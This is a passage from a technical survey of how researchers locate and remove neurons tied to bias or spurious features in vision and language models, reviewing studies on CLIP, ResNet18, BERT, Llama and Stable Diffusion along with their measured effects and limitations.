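A year earlier, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) had found neurons with much uglier associations, without using automatic labels. They studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures from the internet with their captions. For each neuron, they looked at the pictures that activated it most, pictures that a program had optimised to activate it, and the English words that activated it when shown as images. Of 50 sampled neurons, they could interpret 38, and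 another nine were polysemantic with recognisable parts.

Some neurons in CLIP models responded to a single public figure. The Donald Trump neuron activated on photographs, caricatures and campaign slogans, and every CLIP model examined had such a neuron. About 4% of neurons responded to regions of the world, and others to religions, genders, age, pregnancy or disability.

One neuron responded to pictures of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". A neuron for illegal immigration responded to Latin American countries. In its announcement of the research, OpenAI also reported a neuron that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

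Goh and colleagues checked whether the link between terrorism and Islam was limited to one neuron. They compared CLIP's activations for pictures of different words, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. Because all pictures of black text on a white background produce similar activations, they first subtracted the average activations over 10,000 English words. "Terrorist" then scored 0.52 with "Muslims", higher than with any other word that did not contain "terror". Without the subtraction, "terrorism" and "Muslim" scored about 0.98, mostly because of the white background.

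So the association is present in the model as a whole, but whether it affects anyone depends on how people use CLIP. Goh and colleagues caution that a neuron for a sensitive topic does not make a network prejudiced. They found a "toxic" neuron that responds to hate speech and sexual content, and suggest it might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. Deleting that neuron because of its label could remove this ability.

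*Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* measured bias in CLIP's outputs directly. It put each of 374 words, covering ten types of bias, in a prompt, recorded which faces CLIP retrieved from a set of photographs, and found frequent harmful associations. This test didn't involve neurons, and Goh and colleagues did not test retrieval, so the two results together do not show that removing the terrorism and Islam neuron would change which faces CLIP retrieves. *Data Matters Most* (2025), a later audit of similar models, examines how training data and model design jointly shape bias and how debiasing interacts with both. A repair that works on one version of CLIP may therefore not work on another.

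### Deleting the neurons that respond to text

Goh and colleagues also showed that written words can mislead CLIP. When they overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. The MILAN researchers deliberately built a small classifier with the same weakness so they could try to repair it by deleting neurons.

They trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on 10,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Half of the photographs had the correct class name printed in the top left corner. The printed name was a spurious feature, one that goes with the right answer in training but isn't a reason for it. In the 1,000 test photographs, the printed name was random and usually wrong. The network classified 58.8% of these correctly, compared with 69.9% without the misleading text.

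The repair had three steps:

1. The researchers labelled 1,024 neurons and kept the 300 whose labels contained "text", "word" or "letter".
2. They removed each of the 300 on its own and measured how far accuracy fell on validation images, which they had held out from the training data.
3. They ranked the 300 neurons, starting with those whose removal did the least harm, and deleted them one after another. As they went, they tested the network on the misleading photographs.

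Deleting 13 neurons raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 points, to 63.7%, or 49 more correct answers out of 1,000. This closed about 44% of the 11.1-point gap. The result comes from a single trained network.

The researchers settled on 13 neurons by checking the misleading photographs, which a developer unaware of the problem would not have. They therefore also tried using only the validation images, stopping just before accuracy on them fell permanently. With this rule, they deleted eight neurons and gained 3.1 points, or about 28% of the gap.

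Most of the 4.9-point gain in accuracy must have come from restricting the deletions to neurons whose labels mentioned text. A network can sometimes do slightly better after losing neurons it doesn't need, so as a control, the researchers ranked all the neurons in the same way, ignoring the labels, and deleted the least important ones. Accuracy rose by less than one point. This result is better evidence for the labels than their similarity to human descriptions, because wrong labels would have raised accuracy no more than the control did.

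The ranking probably also limited the repair. The validation images resembled the training images, so about half of them had the correct class name in the corner. Removing a neuron that the network relied on to read those names would have lowered validation accuracy, so that neuron would have been placed late in the deletion order. Ranking the neurons on photographs without text would avoid this problem, though the researchers don't report trying it.

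This was also an easier case than social bias. The researchers had planted the spurious feature themselves, so they knew which words to search for and could make as many misleading photographs as they liked. An auditor who suspects that a model treats a religious group badly may not know which feature of the input triggers this.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested how the wording of neurons' labels relates to the effect of deleting them. They took a ResNet18 trained on all of ImageNet and deleted 2% of its neurons at a time. Deleting neurons whose labels combined very different things, such as dog faces and cupcakes, reduced overall accuracy less than deleting random neurons. Deleting neurons whose labels had many adjectives reduced it more than random deletion did. Position in the network may explain some of this, since adjectives were most common in early layers and the unusual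 combinations were most common in late ones.

### Choosing neurons by their effect on a score

Researchers don't need labels to look for the neurons that make a model's results worse. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) did this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are neurons, and the winnings are any score $V$ that someone can compute for the network, such as its accuracy on a particular group of people.

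One can picture it as starting with every neuron disabled and restoring them one at a time in a random order. If $S$ is the set of neurons that came back before neuron $i$, then the value of neuron $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \text{average over all orders of } \big[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\big]$$

A neuron with a negative value lowers the score on average. Ghorbani and Zou disabled neurons by mean ablation, although they call it "zeroing out".

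Averaging over the orders in which neurons are restored matters when neurons duplicate each other. Suppose two neurons cause the same mistake, so that accuracy is 55% if either or both are active and 80% if both are disabled. Disabling only one leaves accuracy at 55%, so a test of one neuron at a time, such as the ranking step in the MILAN experiment, would miss both. In the Shapley calculation, whichever neuron is restored first lowers accuracy by 25 points, and the other has no effect. Each neuron is restored before the other in half of the orders, so each gets a value of −12.5.

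The values are impossible to calculate exactly for a real network, because the number of possible sets of neurons doubles with every extra neuron. Ghorbani and Zou estimated them from random orderings of the neurons and stopped sampling a neuron once it was clear whether it belonged among the 100 most important. Most neurons then needed fewer than 10,000 samples, compared with around 100,000 for plain sampling.

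They applied the method to SqueezeNet, a small image network with 2,976 neurons, which they had trained to classify faces in celebrity photographs as male or female. It was 98.0% accurate on faces from the same collection. On PPB, a set of faces that represents Black women, white women, Black men and white men equally, it classified only 54.7% of Black women correctly, little better than chance.

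Ghorbani and Zou computed how much each neuron affected accuracy on PPB and removed the neurons that lowered it most. Accuracy for Black women rose to 81.9%, and the average over PPB rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell slightly. Removing 105 neurons chosen by another method, neuron conductance, which estimates each neuron's importance from gradients, raised accuracy on PPB to only 88.7%.

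If the four groups are exactly the same size, the 27.2-point gain for Black women accounts for the whole reported rise of 6.8 points in average accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou also report a substantial improvement for white women, so accuracy for men may have fallen somewhat. On the same assumption, accuracy for Black women rose from about 40 points below the average of the other groups to about 13 points below.

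Unlike the search for face neurons, this experiment measured unequal treatment. It required a set of test faces with recorded gender and skin colour, and the score could only reveal problems with the groups in that set. Neuron labels can draw attention to a group that nobody has thought to include in a test. However, Ghorbani and Zou could improve the network without knowing what any of the removed neurons responded to.

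### Searching by meaning

MILAN's labels are ordinary text, so a search for "headscarf" misses a neuron labelled "hijab". In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by comparing meanings instead of words. They crop a neuron's exemplars to the parts that activated it and feed them to a second model, such as CLIP, which converts each exemplar into a list of numbers. Pictures and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They represent the neuron by the average of its exemplars' lists, and in their ImageNet experiments 30 exemplars were enough for a stable average.

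To search, a user types a phrase, which the second model converts in the same way. Each neuron's score is

$$\text{similarity(phrase, neuron)} - \text{similarity(empty phrase, neuron)}$$

The second term corrects for neurons that are moderately similar to almost any text.

SemanticLens also offers a more systematic audit. The auditor lists the valid concepts, which should matter for a task, and the spurious ones, which should not. For a network that detects melanoma, the valid concepts could come from the ABCDE rule that doctors use, which covers features such as asymmetry and an irregular border. A program compares every neuron with both lists and classifies it as valid, spurious or, if it matches neither list, unexpected. The auditor can then examine the unexpected neurons, which may reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for.

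The method also includes attribution, which calculates how much each neuron contributed to a given output. Dreyer and colleagues present it as a way to filter search results for the neurons that matter to a decision. In the audit of blurred models, attribution could have indicated whether the neurons for female faces contributed to the classifiers' answers.

If the version of CLIP used to search for neurons associates Muslims with terrorism, as the one Goh and colleagues studied does, a search for "terrorism" could return neurons that respond to mosques or Arabic writing. The auditor would then blame the model under examination for an association that came from CLIP.

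### Concept neurons in image generators

Developers of image generators have a more direct reason to remove concepts, because people can use the models to make nude images or copy protected artworks. According to *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Bau and colleagues had already used exemplars to find neurons that make an image generator produce particular objects.

In *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, Yang, Cao and Xu (2024) looked for neurons linked to particular concepts in Stable Diffusion v1.4, without using labels. This model makes an image by removing random noise step by step, guided by the user's prompt. Developers can "erase" a concept by training the model further so that prompts for the concept produce something else. The researchers gave the same prompts to the original model and to an erased version, and in each layer they picked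 the five neurons whose activations had dropped most. They called these concept neurons, and found sets for nudity, Van Gogh's style and churches.

Adversarial prompts, which are carefully worded to bring an erased concept back, made the activations of the concept neurons rise again, and the erased content reappeared in the images. The extra training had lowered these neurons' activations on ordinary prompts, but the model could still produce the concept.

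Yang and colleagues explain that they did not delete the concept neurons because some of them might also control colours or materials in general. Deleting those neurons could damage images unrelated to nudity or Van Gogh.

Yang and colleagues deleted individual weights. They multiplied each weight by a number between 0 and 1, starting close to 1, and trained only these multipliers until the model no longer produced the unwanted concept. They then set any weight whose multiplier ended below a threshold, usually 0.5, to zero and returned the rest to their original values. They report that this improved resistance to adversarial prompts by nearly 40% for nudity and other explicit content, and by 30% for artistic styles. A developer can undo the change because the method only needs to store a list of which weights to switch off.

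Their results do not show how well deleting whole neurons would have worked. The set of concept neurons also depends on the erasing method they used for the comparison, so it would not include a neuron that helps produce nudity but that the method left unchanged.

Ghorbani and Zou removed 16 neurons from an image classifier, which cut the success rate of an attack from nearly 100% to 0.1% but also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 74% to 67%. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew which neurons were missing could design a new attack against the edited network.

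### Monitor, a search tool for a language model

Neurons can affect the captions a model writes as well as the images it generates. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes neurons in a language model that respond to image content, and reports that changing their activations can remove concepts from the captions.

Monitor, which Transluce released in October 2024, is probably the most complete tool of this kind for a language model on its own. It uses the labels that Choi and colleagues wrote for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A user can search for neurons by typing an ordinary description and then steer the model by changing its internal activations while it runs. Transluce presented it as a first step towards teams of AI agents that map the inside of another AI system.

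In the talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt says that he and his colleagues used Monitor to investigate why language models often claim that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. A tool like this suits this kind of question because the user can read the labels of the active neurons, guess what went wrong, and test the guess by changing those neurons. But someone who tries enough neurons will eventually find one that changes the answer, whatever its label is. To show that the label explains the mistake, the user would have to make the same change on new questions and compare its effect with the effect of changing other neurons.

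Searching for bias is harder, because a label that mentions bias may describe text about bias rather than biased behaviour. Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled model components, lists a GPT-2 feature labelled as relating to bias and discrimination, especially around gender and race. The words it promotes most strongly are "bias", "biases" and "biased", and it activates on about one token in 25,000. Suppressing this feature would presumably make GPT-2 less likely to write about discrimination, but there is no reason to expect the model to discriminate less. In a model that sometimes warns users about unfair assumptions, the same change could remove the warnings.

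Companies can also withdraw these tools. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a similar interface for Llama-3-8B that used sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. By February 2026, the company had retired both the interface and its API. An auditor whose findings depended on that service would now have to rebuild it before anyone could check those findings.

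### When a search finds nothing

A model could still be biased even if an auditor searched all its neuron labels for terms about race and religion and found no matches.

The relevant information may not belong to any single neuron. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood. They looked for a San Francisco neuron but never found one, and the information did not break down neatly into neurons for "California" and "city" either. They believe it is spread over many neurons in a more complicated way. Most of the people CLIP can recognise also have no dedicated neuron. If CLIP can represent a city and a celebrity without dedicated neurons, it can represent an ethnic group that way too.

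A neuron can also respond to a group that its label doesn't mention. Goh and colleagues sorted more than 400 pictures by how strongly they activated one of CLIP's neurons for Africa. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are far more common, came mostly from pictures of people and depended largely on their ethnicity. Labelling methods use the strongest activations, so they would probably call this a neuron for African countries and flags and leave out ethnicity.

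With polysemantic neurons, a search by meaning can miss the less common concept. Suppose that 27 of a neuron's 30 exemplars show traffic cones and three show headscarves, and that the second model represents these two things by lists of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0. The average for the neuron is then 0.9 of the list for cones plus 0.1 of the list for headscarves. Its similarity to "headscarf" is

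$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.1^2}} \approx 0.11$$

while a neuron that responded only to headscarves would score 1. A threshold low enough to include the mixed neuron would probably also let in a great many irrelevant ones.

An auditor searching neuron labels for signs of bias may not think of the right words. Goh and colleagues point out that CLIP could be biased against parents when a child's drawing is in the background, and that researchers are less alert to this than to bias about race or gender. A neuron that produced such a bias might have the accurate label "children's drawings", which sounds harmless and wouldn't turn up in a search for "parents" or "family status".

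Finally, a model can treat a group worse because it has too few neurons that respond to that group. If a face classifier learned almost entirely from pictures of white people, it might have no neurons that pick out the features it needs to classify Black women correctly. The search would find nothing to delete, since the errors would come from missing neurons. A lack of neurons can't fully explain the errors of the network that Ghorbani and Zou repaired, because its accuracy for Black women rose by 27 points after they removed neurons. They knew the network needed repair because they had tested it on faces from each group.

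## How are the neurons behind biased answers traced without labels?

Ghorbani and Zou improved a face classifier by removing neurons that nobody had described, and most work on bias in language models also removes neurons without describing them. Researchers write a prompt likely to produce a stereotyped answer, calculate how much each neuron contributes to that answer, and remove the neurons that contribute most. They don't need labels for any of these steps, and a label would usually describe what activates a neuron rather than how the neuron affects the answer.

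Contribution also differs from the measure that picked out neuron 166 in Llama-3.2-1B, which was how much a neuron's activation changes with the group in the prompt. Martra and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron that scores high on their measure may be amplifying the bias or suppressing it. When they removed only the top-ranked neuron, the model's continuations of five of the nine prompts did not change. A contribution can be positive or negative, so a researcher can select only the neurons that push the model towards the biased answer.

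### Knowledge neurons

The usual calculation comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, by Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), which studied facts rather than bias. The researchers used BERT, a language model that fills in blanks. Given "The capital of Ireland is ___", BERT assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the researchers looked for the neurons that raise the probability of "Dublin".

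The method uses gradients to avoid testing each neuron separately. A gradient is the rate at which the probability changes as a neuron's activation changes, and software can calculate it for many neurons at once. For a fact with nine prompts, the method took 13.3 seconds on average. Removing the neurons one at a time and measuring the probability would have taken more than 330,000 runs, because the version of BERT used has 36,864 neurons in its feed-forward blocks.

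The gradient at the neuron's real activation can be misleading. If the neuron has already pushed the probability about as high as it can, a little more activation changes almost nothing, and the gradient is close to zero. Integrated gradients, a general method from 2017, avoids this by adding up the gradients along the whole path from zero to the real activation. For neuron $i$,

$$\mathrm{Attr}(i) = \bar{a}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{a}_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

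Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the neuron's real activation on the prompt, and $P(\alpha \bar{a}_i)$ is the probability of the right answer when that activation is multiplied by $\alpha$, which rises from 0 to 1. In practice, Dai and colleagues took the gradient at 20 evenly spaced points and multiplied the average by $\bar{a}_i$.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and the gradients at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 are 0.20, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02. The average gradient is 0.10, so the attribution is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20. The neuron therefore adds about 20 percentage points to the probability of "Dublin". Using only the last gradient would have given 2 × 0.02 = 0.04.

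The formula changes only one neuron at a time, so the integral equals the probability with the neuron intact minus the probability with its activation set to zero. The attribution therefore estimates the effect of zero ablation and, like other one-at-a-time tests, can miss neurons that duplicate each other.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. Some of these would be responding to the prompt's grammar or to a particular word in it. To remove them, the researchers repeated the calculation with several differently worded prompts about the same fact and kept only the neurons that passed in most of them. They first required a neuron to pass in 70% of the prompts, then adjusted this figure until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The final average of 4.13 is therefore partly a result of how they set the filter,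 so it doesn't show how few neurons a fact needs.

Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations increased it by 31%. When the researchers chose neurons by activation alone, setting them to zero reduced the probability by only 1.5%, and doubling their activations also reduced it slightly. This is good evidence that attribution finds influential neurons that choosing by activation misses.

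They also tried to erase whole types of fact, such as people's places of birth, by removing 20 neurons for each type. They measured the result with perplexity, which for a single blank is 1 divided by the probability of the right word. Removing the neurons for places of birth raised perplexity by 107% for those facts and by 1% for other facts. The right birthplaces became about half as probable, which is well short of erasing them. They were already improbable before the edit, when perplexity was 1,450.

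Dai and colleagues call these experiments a proof of concept. They note that they tested only factual knowledge in one-word blanks and did not explore how the neurons interact. Others have since questioned whether such neurons store facts.

### The gap between two groups

Bias usually involves a comparison between groups, which a method that traces one answer at a time doesn't measure. In "The gender of this lonely person is ___", BERT might give "female" a higher probability than "male". A neuron that helps BERT produce gender words in general would raise both probabilities and get a high attribution for each. Removing it would make BERT worse at producing gender words without narrowing the gap between the two probabilities.

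Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil Is in the Neurons*, therefore applied integrated gradients to the difference between the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{IG}^2(i) = \bar{a}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, \big|P(d_1 \mid \alpha \bar{a}_i) - P(d_2 \mid \alpha \bar{a}_i)\big|}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are words for the two groups. They call this Integrated Gap Gradients. A neuron that raises both probabilities equally scores zero, and a neuron that widens the gap in either direction gets a positive score. Their repair, Bias Neuron Suppression, sets to zero every neuron that scores at least 20% of the highest score.

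The 193,800 prompts combined 17 sentence templates, 600 positive and negative adjectives and 19 pairs of groups. In BERT, the number of neurons traced ranged from about one on average for gender to about 15 for ethnicity. A later method, *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, first searches for the adjectives and nouns that trigger stereotypes in a model, so it depends less on researchers' lists.

Liu and colleagues first tested the neurons on the same kind of prompt they had used to select them. In FairBERTa, a model trained on rewritten text to reduce stereotypes, suppressing the neurons for women, men and negative adjectives narrowed the gap by 23%. Doubling their activations widened it by 29%, and changing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

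The gap between the probabilities of "female" and "male" can narrow without the model becoming fairer. If the probability of "female" falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and that of "male" falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the gap halves from 0.20 to 0.10 only because the model has become less likely to write either word. It is still three times as likely to write "female" as "male".

The second test, StereoSet, doesn't have this problem, because it only compares the probabilities the model assigns to different sentences. For example, it compares "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" with the same sentence using "determined" instead of "soft". The stereotype score is the percentage of cases where the model prefers the stereotyped sentence, so 50 means no preference. The language score is the percentage of cases where the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a third, nonsensical one ("more fish than boys").

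| Model and edit | Stereotype score (ideal 50) | Language score (ideal 100) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, unedited | 56.93 | 87.29 |
| BERT, Bias Neuron Suppression | 52.78 | 86.64 |
| BERT, neurons for either group removed | 51.01 | 31.47 |
| RoBERTa, unedited | 62.46 | 91.70 |
| RoBERTa, Bias Neuron Suppression | 57.43 | 91.39 |
| RoBERTa, neurons for either group removed | 53.82 | 30.61 |

On StereoSet, Bias Neuron Suppression moved BERT 60% of the way to a score of 50 and RoBERTa, a similar model, 40% of the way, while the language scores barely changed. This is stronger evidence than the narrower gap because the neurons were chosen using other sentences.

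For comparison, Liu and colleagues also removed every neuron that ordinary integrated gradients found important for either group. This produced the best stereotype scores in the table, but only because it badly damaged the models' ability to process language. A language score of 31 is worse than chance, and a model that can't tell sensible text from nonsense will show little preference between two stereotypes. A bias score therefore means little unless the researchers also report what else the model can still do.

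The neurons were also quite specific to each bias. For ethnicity in BERT, about 11 of the 15 neurons stayed the same when only the wording of the prompt changed, but on average fewer than one stayed the same when the pair of groups or the type of adjective changed. Removing the neurons behind one stereotype about Black people therefore may not fix another.

Liu and colleagues found almost as many bias neurons in FairBERTa as in RoBERTa (10.06 and 10.35 on average), although FairBERTa is less biased. Many of FairBERTa's bias neurons were in early layers instead of late ones, and they suggest that retraining had moved them away from the output. The similar counts are weak evidence of how much bias remained, because the threshold depends on each model's highest score. If every neuron's contribution were halved, the method would select the same number.

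### Models that follow instructions

CRISPR (2024) adapted this approach from BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks, to the instruction-following models most people now use. It calculates how much each neuron contributes to biased answers and removes the top contributors. Its developers reported that removing as few as three neurons could reduce bias without hurting the model's performance. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) extends this kind of attribution to conversations. It averages each neuron's score over differently worded versions of an instruction, so that the ranking depends less on the wording. It also separates a neuron's effect on the current reply from what carries over from earlier replies.

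CRISPR did less well when other researchers tested it. Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, applied it to two Llama 3 models and a Qwen3 model and report that it, like some other methods, substantially reduced performance on tests of common sense and science. They were comparing it with their own method, so they had less reason than CRISPR's developers to look for settings that suited it. Still, their explanation that neurons involved in bias also do other things is plausible.

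Their alternative is to strengthen neurons instead of removing them. They ask the model questions such as whether it is racial bias to believe that one race is better at solving problems. They use Dai and colleagues' formula to find the neurons that contribute most to the right answer, "Yes" or "No", and multiply those neurons' activations whenever the model runs. They report that 45 such questions are enough. They also report that their method had the best bias score for every model and type of bias they tested on the ambiguous questions in BBQ, the test of stereotypes in question answering that Martra and colleagues also used.

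Gamboa, Feng and Lee give the clearest figures for current models in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). They adapted Integrated Gap Gradients to three instruction-following models and four languages (English, Chinese, German and Filipino). They subtracted the probability of the less stereotyped answer from that of the more stereotyped one and kept the sign, so a neuron scores high only if it pushes towards the stereotype. They chose the neurons using CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences that differ in the group mentioned, and tested the edited models on BBQ. They also tested the models' general knowledge to see what else had changed.

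| Model | Bias score before | Bias score after | Knowledge accuracy before | Knowledge accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

Llama's bias score fell by 85%, but the model lost ten percentage points of accuracy in general knowledge. Olmo lost very little knowledge, but its bias score fell by only 26%. Gamboa and colleagues conclude that developers should take care when they alter such neurons. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) reports that editing even two neurons in an early layer can destroy all of a model's abilities, because later neurons depend on those two.

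The bias score itself needs some care. Gamboa and colleagues used BBQ questions that don't contain enough information to choose between two people, so the right answer is always "unknown". The score is

$$s = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times (2b - 1)$$

where $b$ is the share of the stereotyped person among the answers that name somebody. Suppose a model answers "unknown" 30% of the time and otherwise picks the stereotyped person in 80% of cases. Its score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If an edit makes it answer "unknown" 80% of the time, the score falls to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, although the model is just as likely to pick the stereotyped person whenever it does choose.

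Answering "unknown" more often is an improvement on these questions, but BBQ also includes questions where the text gives the answer and "unknown" is wrong. Without results on those, it's hard to tell whether Llama became fairer or just less likely to name anyone.

### One stereotype from start to finish

Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, went back to BERT and to the original method for facts. They wanted to know whether BERT holds stereotypes in the same way as facts, and whether developers could remove them from models used in software engineering. From CrowS-Pairs, they built 1,018 stereotypes in nine categories, each with three parts (a group, a relation and a trait), like the fact "Ireland, capital, Dublin". One stereotype about age went through these steps:

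1. CrowS-Pairs contains the sentence "Young people today are lazy and don't want to work hard." GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, helped to turn it into "young people, lack, work ethic". The researchers reviewed its output by hand.
2. GPT-4o mini wrote ten sentences that express the stereotype but leave out the group. One was "___ are often accused of lacking work ethic."
3. The researchers calculated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the missing group, averaged this over the ten sentences, and kept the top neurons. Across four versions of BERT, this left between one and three neurons per stereotype on average.
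4. They set the selected neurons to zero, one category at a time. This removed 13 to 18 neurons on average, depending on the version.
5. They ran the prompts again and measured how far perplexity had risen, which shows how much less probable the missing group had become. As a control, they did the same with prompts from the other categories.

The reported ratio for the rise in perplexity on the targeted prompts averaged between 1.71 and 2.34, depending on the version of BERT. The effect was much larger for stereotypes about race and colour than for any other category. But the paper describes no separate prompts for the re-test, so the same sentences were used to select the neurons and to measure the result. If neurons are chosen because they raise the probability of "young people" in ten sentences, removing them should lower it in those ten sentences. Such a drop confirms that the attribution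 formula works, but it doesn't show what BERT would do with a new sentence about young people and work. *Breaking Down Bias*, a 2025 study, found that even when researchers use new prompts, the benefit shrinks quickly as the context changes.

The edit also affected the control prompts. Voria and colleagues report a rise of about 70% to 130% on targeted prompts, and their figures for the control prompts, read the same way, show a rise of 30% to 103%. In one version of BERT, the two figures were close (2.34 for targeted prompts and 2.03 for control prompts). Since the control prompts were stereotypes too, the edit could have weakened several stereotypes at once or made BERT worse at filling in blanks in general. A control with ordinary sentences would have helped separate these explanations.

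The prompt also doesn't distinguish a model's prejudice from its ability to recognise prejudice. Young people are often accused of lacking a work ethic, so a model that completes the sentence this way is correctly reporting a common prejudice. An edit that makes this completion less probable might make the model less prejudiced, or it might make the model less able to recognise the prejudice. Pan and colleagues reduced bias by strengthening the neurons that help a model recognise it, which suggests that the second outcome could be harmful.

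Perplexity also doesn't show which words replace the missing group. If the probability of "young people" falls from 0.20 to 0.10, perplexity doubles from 5 to 10, whether the lost probability goes to "some workers" or to "immigrants". In the second case, the model has replaced one stereotype with another. Something similar happened in *NEAT* (2025), which looked for the neurons behind male and female answers in sentences where the gender was ambiguous. Removing 11 "male" neurons cut accuracy on male answers from 98.37% to 5.00% and raised it on female ones. The neurons strongly affected the model's answers, but removing them didn't make the model fair, because it could no longer give most of the male answers.

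Voria and colleagues acknowledge that they used a language model to write the prompts, but say they reviewed and corrected the results by hand. They also acknowledge testing only BERT models, which they chose because the original method was designed for BERT and software engineers still use BERT widely. They considered whether stereotypes might activate neurons differently from facts, but found that the number of neurons and their positions in the network closely matched those in Dai and colleagues' study. The matching number is weak support, because they used the same settings, which Dai and colleagues had adjusted to produce a small number of neurons.

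The researchers also tested the edited models on five software-engineering tasks, including detecting rude comments, judging the tone of a message and classifying its sentiment. They say that accuracy changed by no more than 2–3%, but their table shows average drops of 20 percentage points for tone and 23 for sentiment. These drops came entirely from a BERT model with no training for the task, which lost 40 points on tone and 46 on sentiment, while the models trained for each task lost no accuracy.

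The trained models matter more, since nobody would use an untrained one to classify comments. On rudeness, tone and sentiment, their accuracy was the same to three decimal places before and after the edit. Voria and colleagues take this as a sign that removing the neurons is safe, but it probably also means that very few of the models' decisions changed. The researchers did not test whether those decisions treated groups equally. If one of these models was more likely to call a comment rude when it mentioned Muslims, it probably still was after the edit.

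## Does removing bias neurons work in situations it was not tuned on?

Voria and colleagues used the same sentences to choose neurons and to measure the effect of removing them. A developer also needs to know whether removal works on new requests from users. *Breaking Down Bias* (Ma, Salinas and colleagues, 2025) tested this by choosing neurons with one set of requests and measuring the model's bias on another.

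### Lower offers for Black sellers

The researchers asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for advice about buying things. In a typical prompt, the user wants to buy a car from Jamal Washington and asks how many dollars to offer first. The other prompts about cars differed only in the seller's name. The researchers used 64 names that Americans strongly associate with either Black or white people, and ran each prompt 100 times because the model's answers vary. They tried 30 products and kept the ten with the largest gaps in suggested offers between the two groups, including cars, pianos and televisions.

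The model suggested lower offers to sellers with Black-associated names. To compare a gap in car prices with a gap in chair prices, Ma and colleagues used the standardised mean difference (SMD):

$$\mathrm{SMD} = \frac{\text{average offer for Black names} - \text{average offer for white names}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

The pooled standard deviation measures how much the offers vary within each group. If offers average $470 for Black sellers and $500 for white sellers, and the standard deviation is $50, the SMD is −0.6. The actual SMD averaged −0.59 over the ten products. At that SMD, if the offers follow a bell curve, a random offer to a Black seller is lower than a random offer to a white seller about 66% of the time. With no gap, it would be 50%.

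To choose neurons, the researchers gave every neuron a score for each prompt:

$$S_n = \sum_t a_{t,n}\, w_n$$

Here $a_{t,n}$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, and $w_n$ denotes its output weights. The score reflects how much the neuron passes on to the next part of the network. Unlike the attributions in the previous section, it does not account for whether the neuron raises or lowers the offer.

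For each product, the researchers ranked the neurons by their average score over the Black names and, separately, over the white names. They took the top 40% of the first ranking, excluding neurons also in the top 35% of the second. This left neurons that were important for Black names and less so for white ones, and they set the activations of these neurons to zero.

This rule selects at least 5% of the neurons, even if the two rankings agree almost perfectly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same design, has 458,752 neurons in its feed-forward blocks, and 5% of that is almost 23,000, whereas Voria and colleagues removed fewer than 20. Ma and colleagues also counted units in the attention parts of the model as neurons, but removed a smaller share of those.

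Ma and colleagues then ran three tests, each further from the prompts that had supplied the neurons:

1. They removed the neurons chosen for one product and measured the offers for that same product.
2. They removed only the neurons that appeared in the sets for all nine other products, and measured the offers for the tenth.
3. They removed only the neurons that appeared in the sets for nine prompts on other subjects, and measured the offers for all ten products. These prompts concerned services such as tax preparation, activities such as skiing, and finances such as childcare costs.

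They repeated the tests with attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another.

| Prompts used to choose what to remove | SMD after removing neurons | SMD after removing attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Nine other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Nine prompts on other subjects | −0.37 | −0.57 |

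Removing neurons chosen for the same product left only a small gap in the opposite direction. Removing neurons chosen from other products closed about two thirds of the original gap, and removing neurons chosen from other subjects closed 37%. Removing attention heads was less effective in every test.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in context-specific ways. They found no "bias neuron" that affects all kinds of advice, so they argue that legal responsibility should fall on the companies that deploy a model for a particular use.

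### Fewer neurons or the wrong neurons?

The results fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a simpler one. The second and third tests removed only the neurons shared by nine sets, and there can be far fewer of these than there are in any one set.

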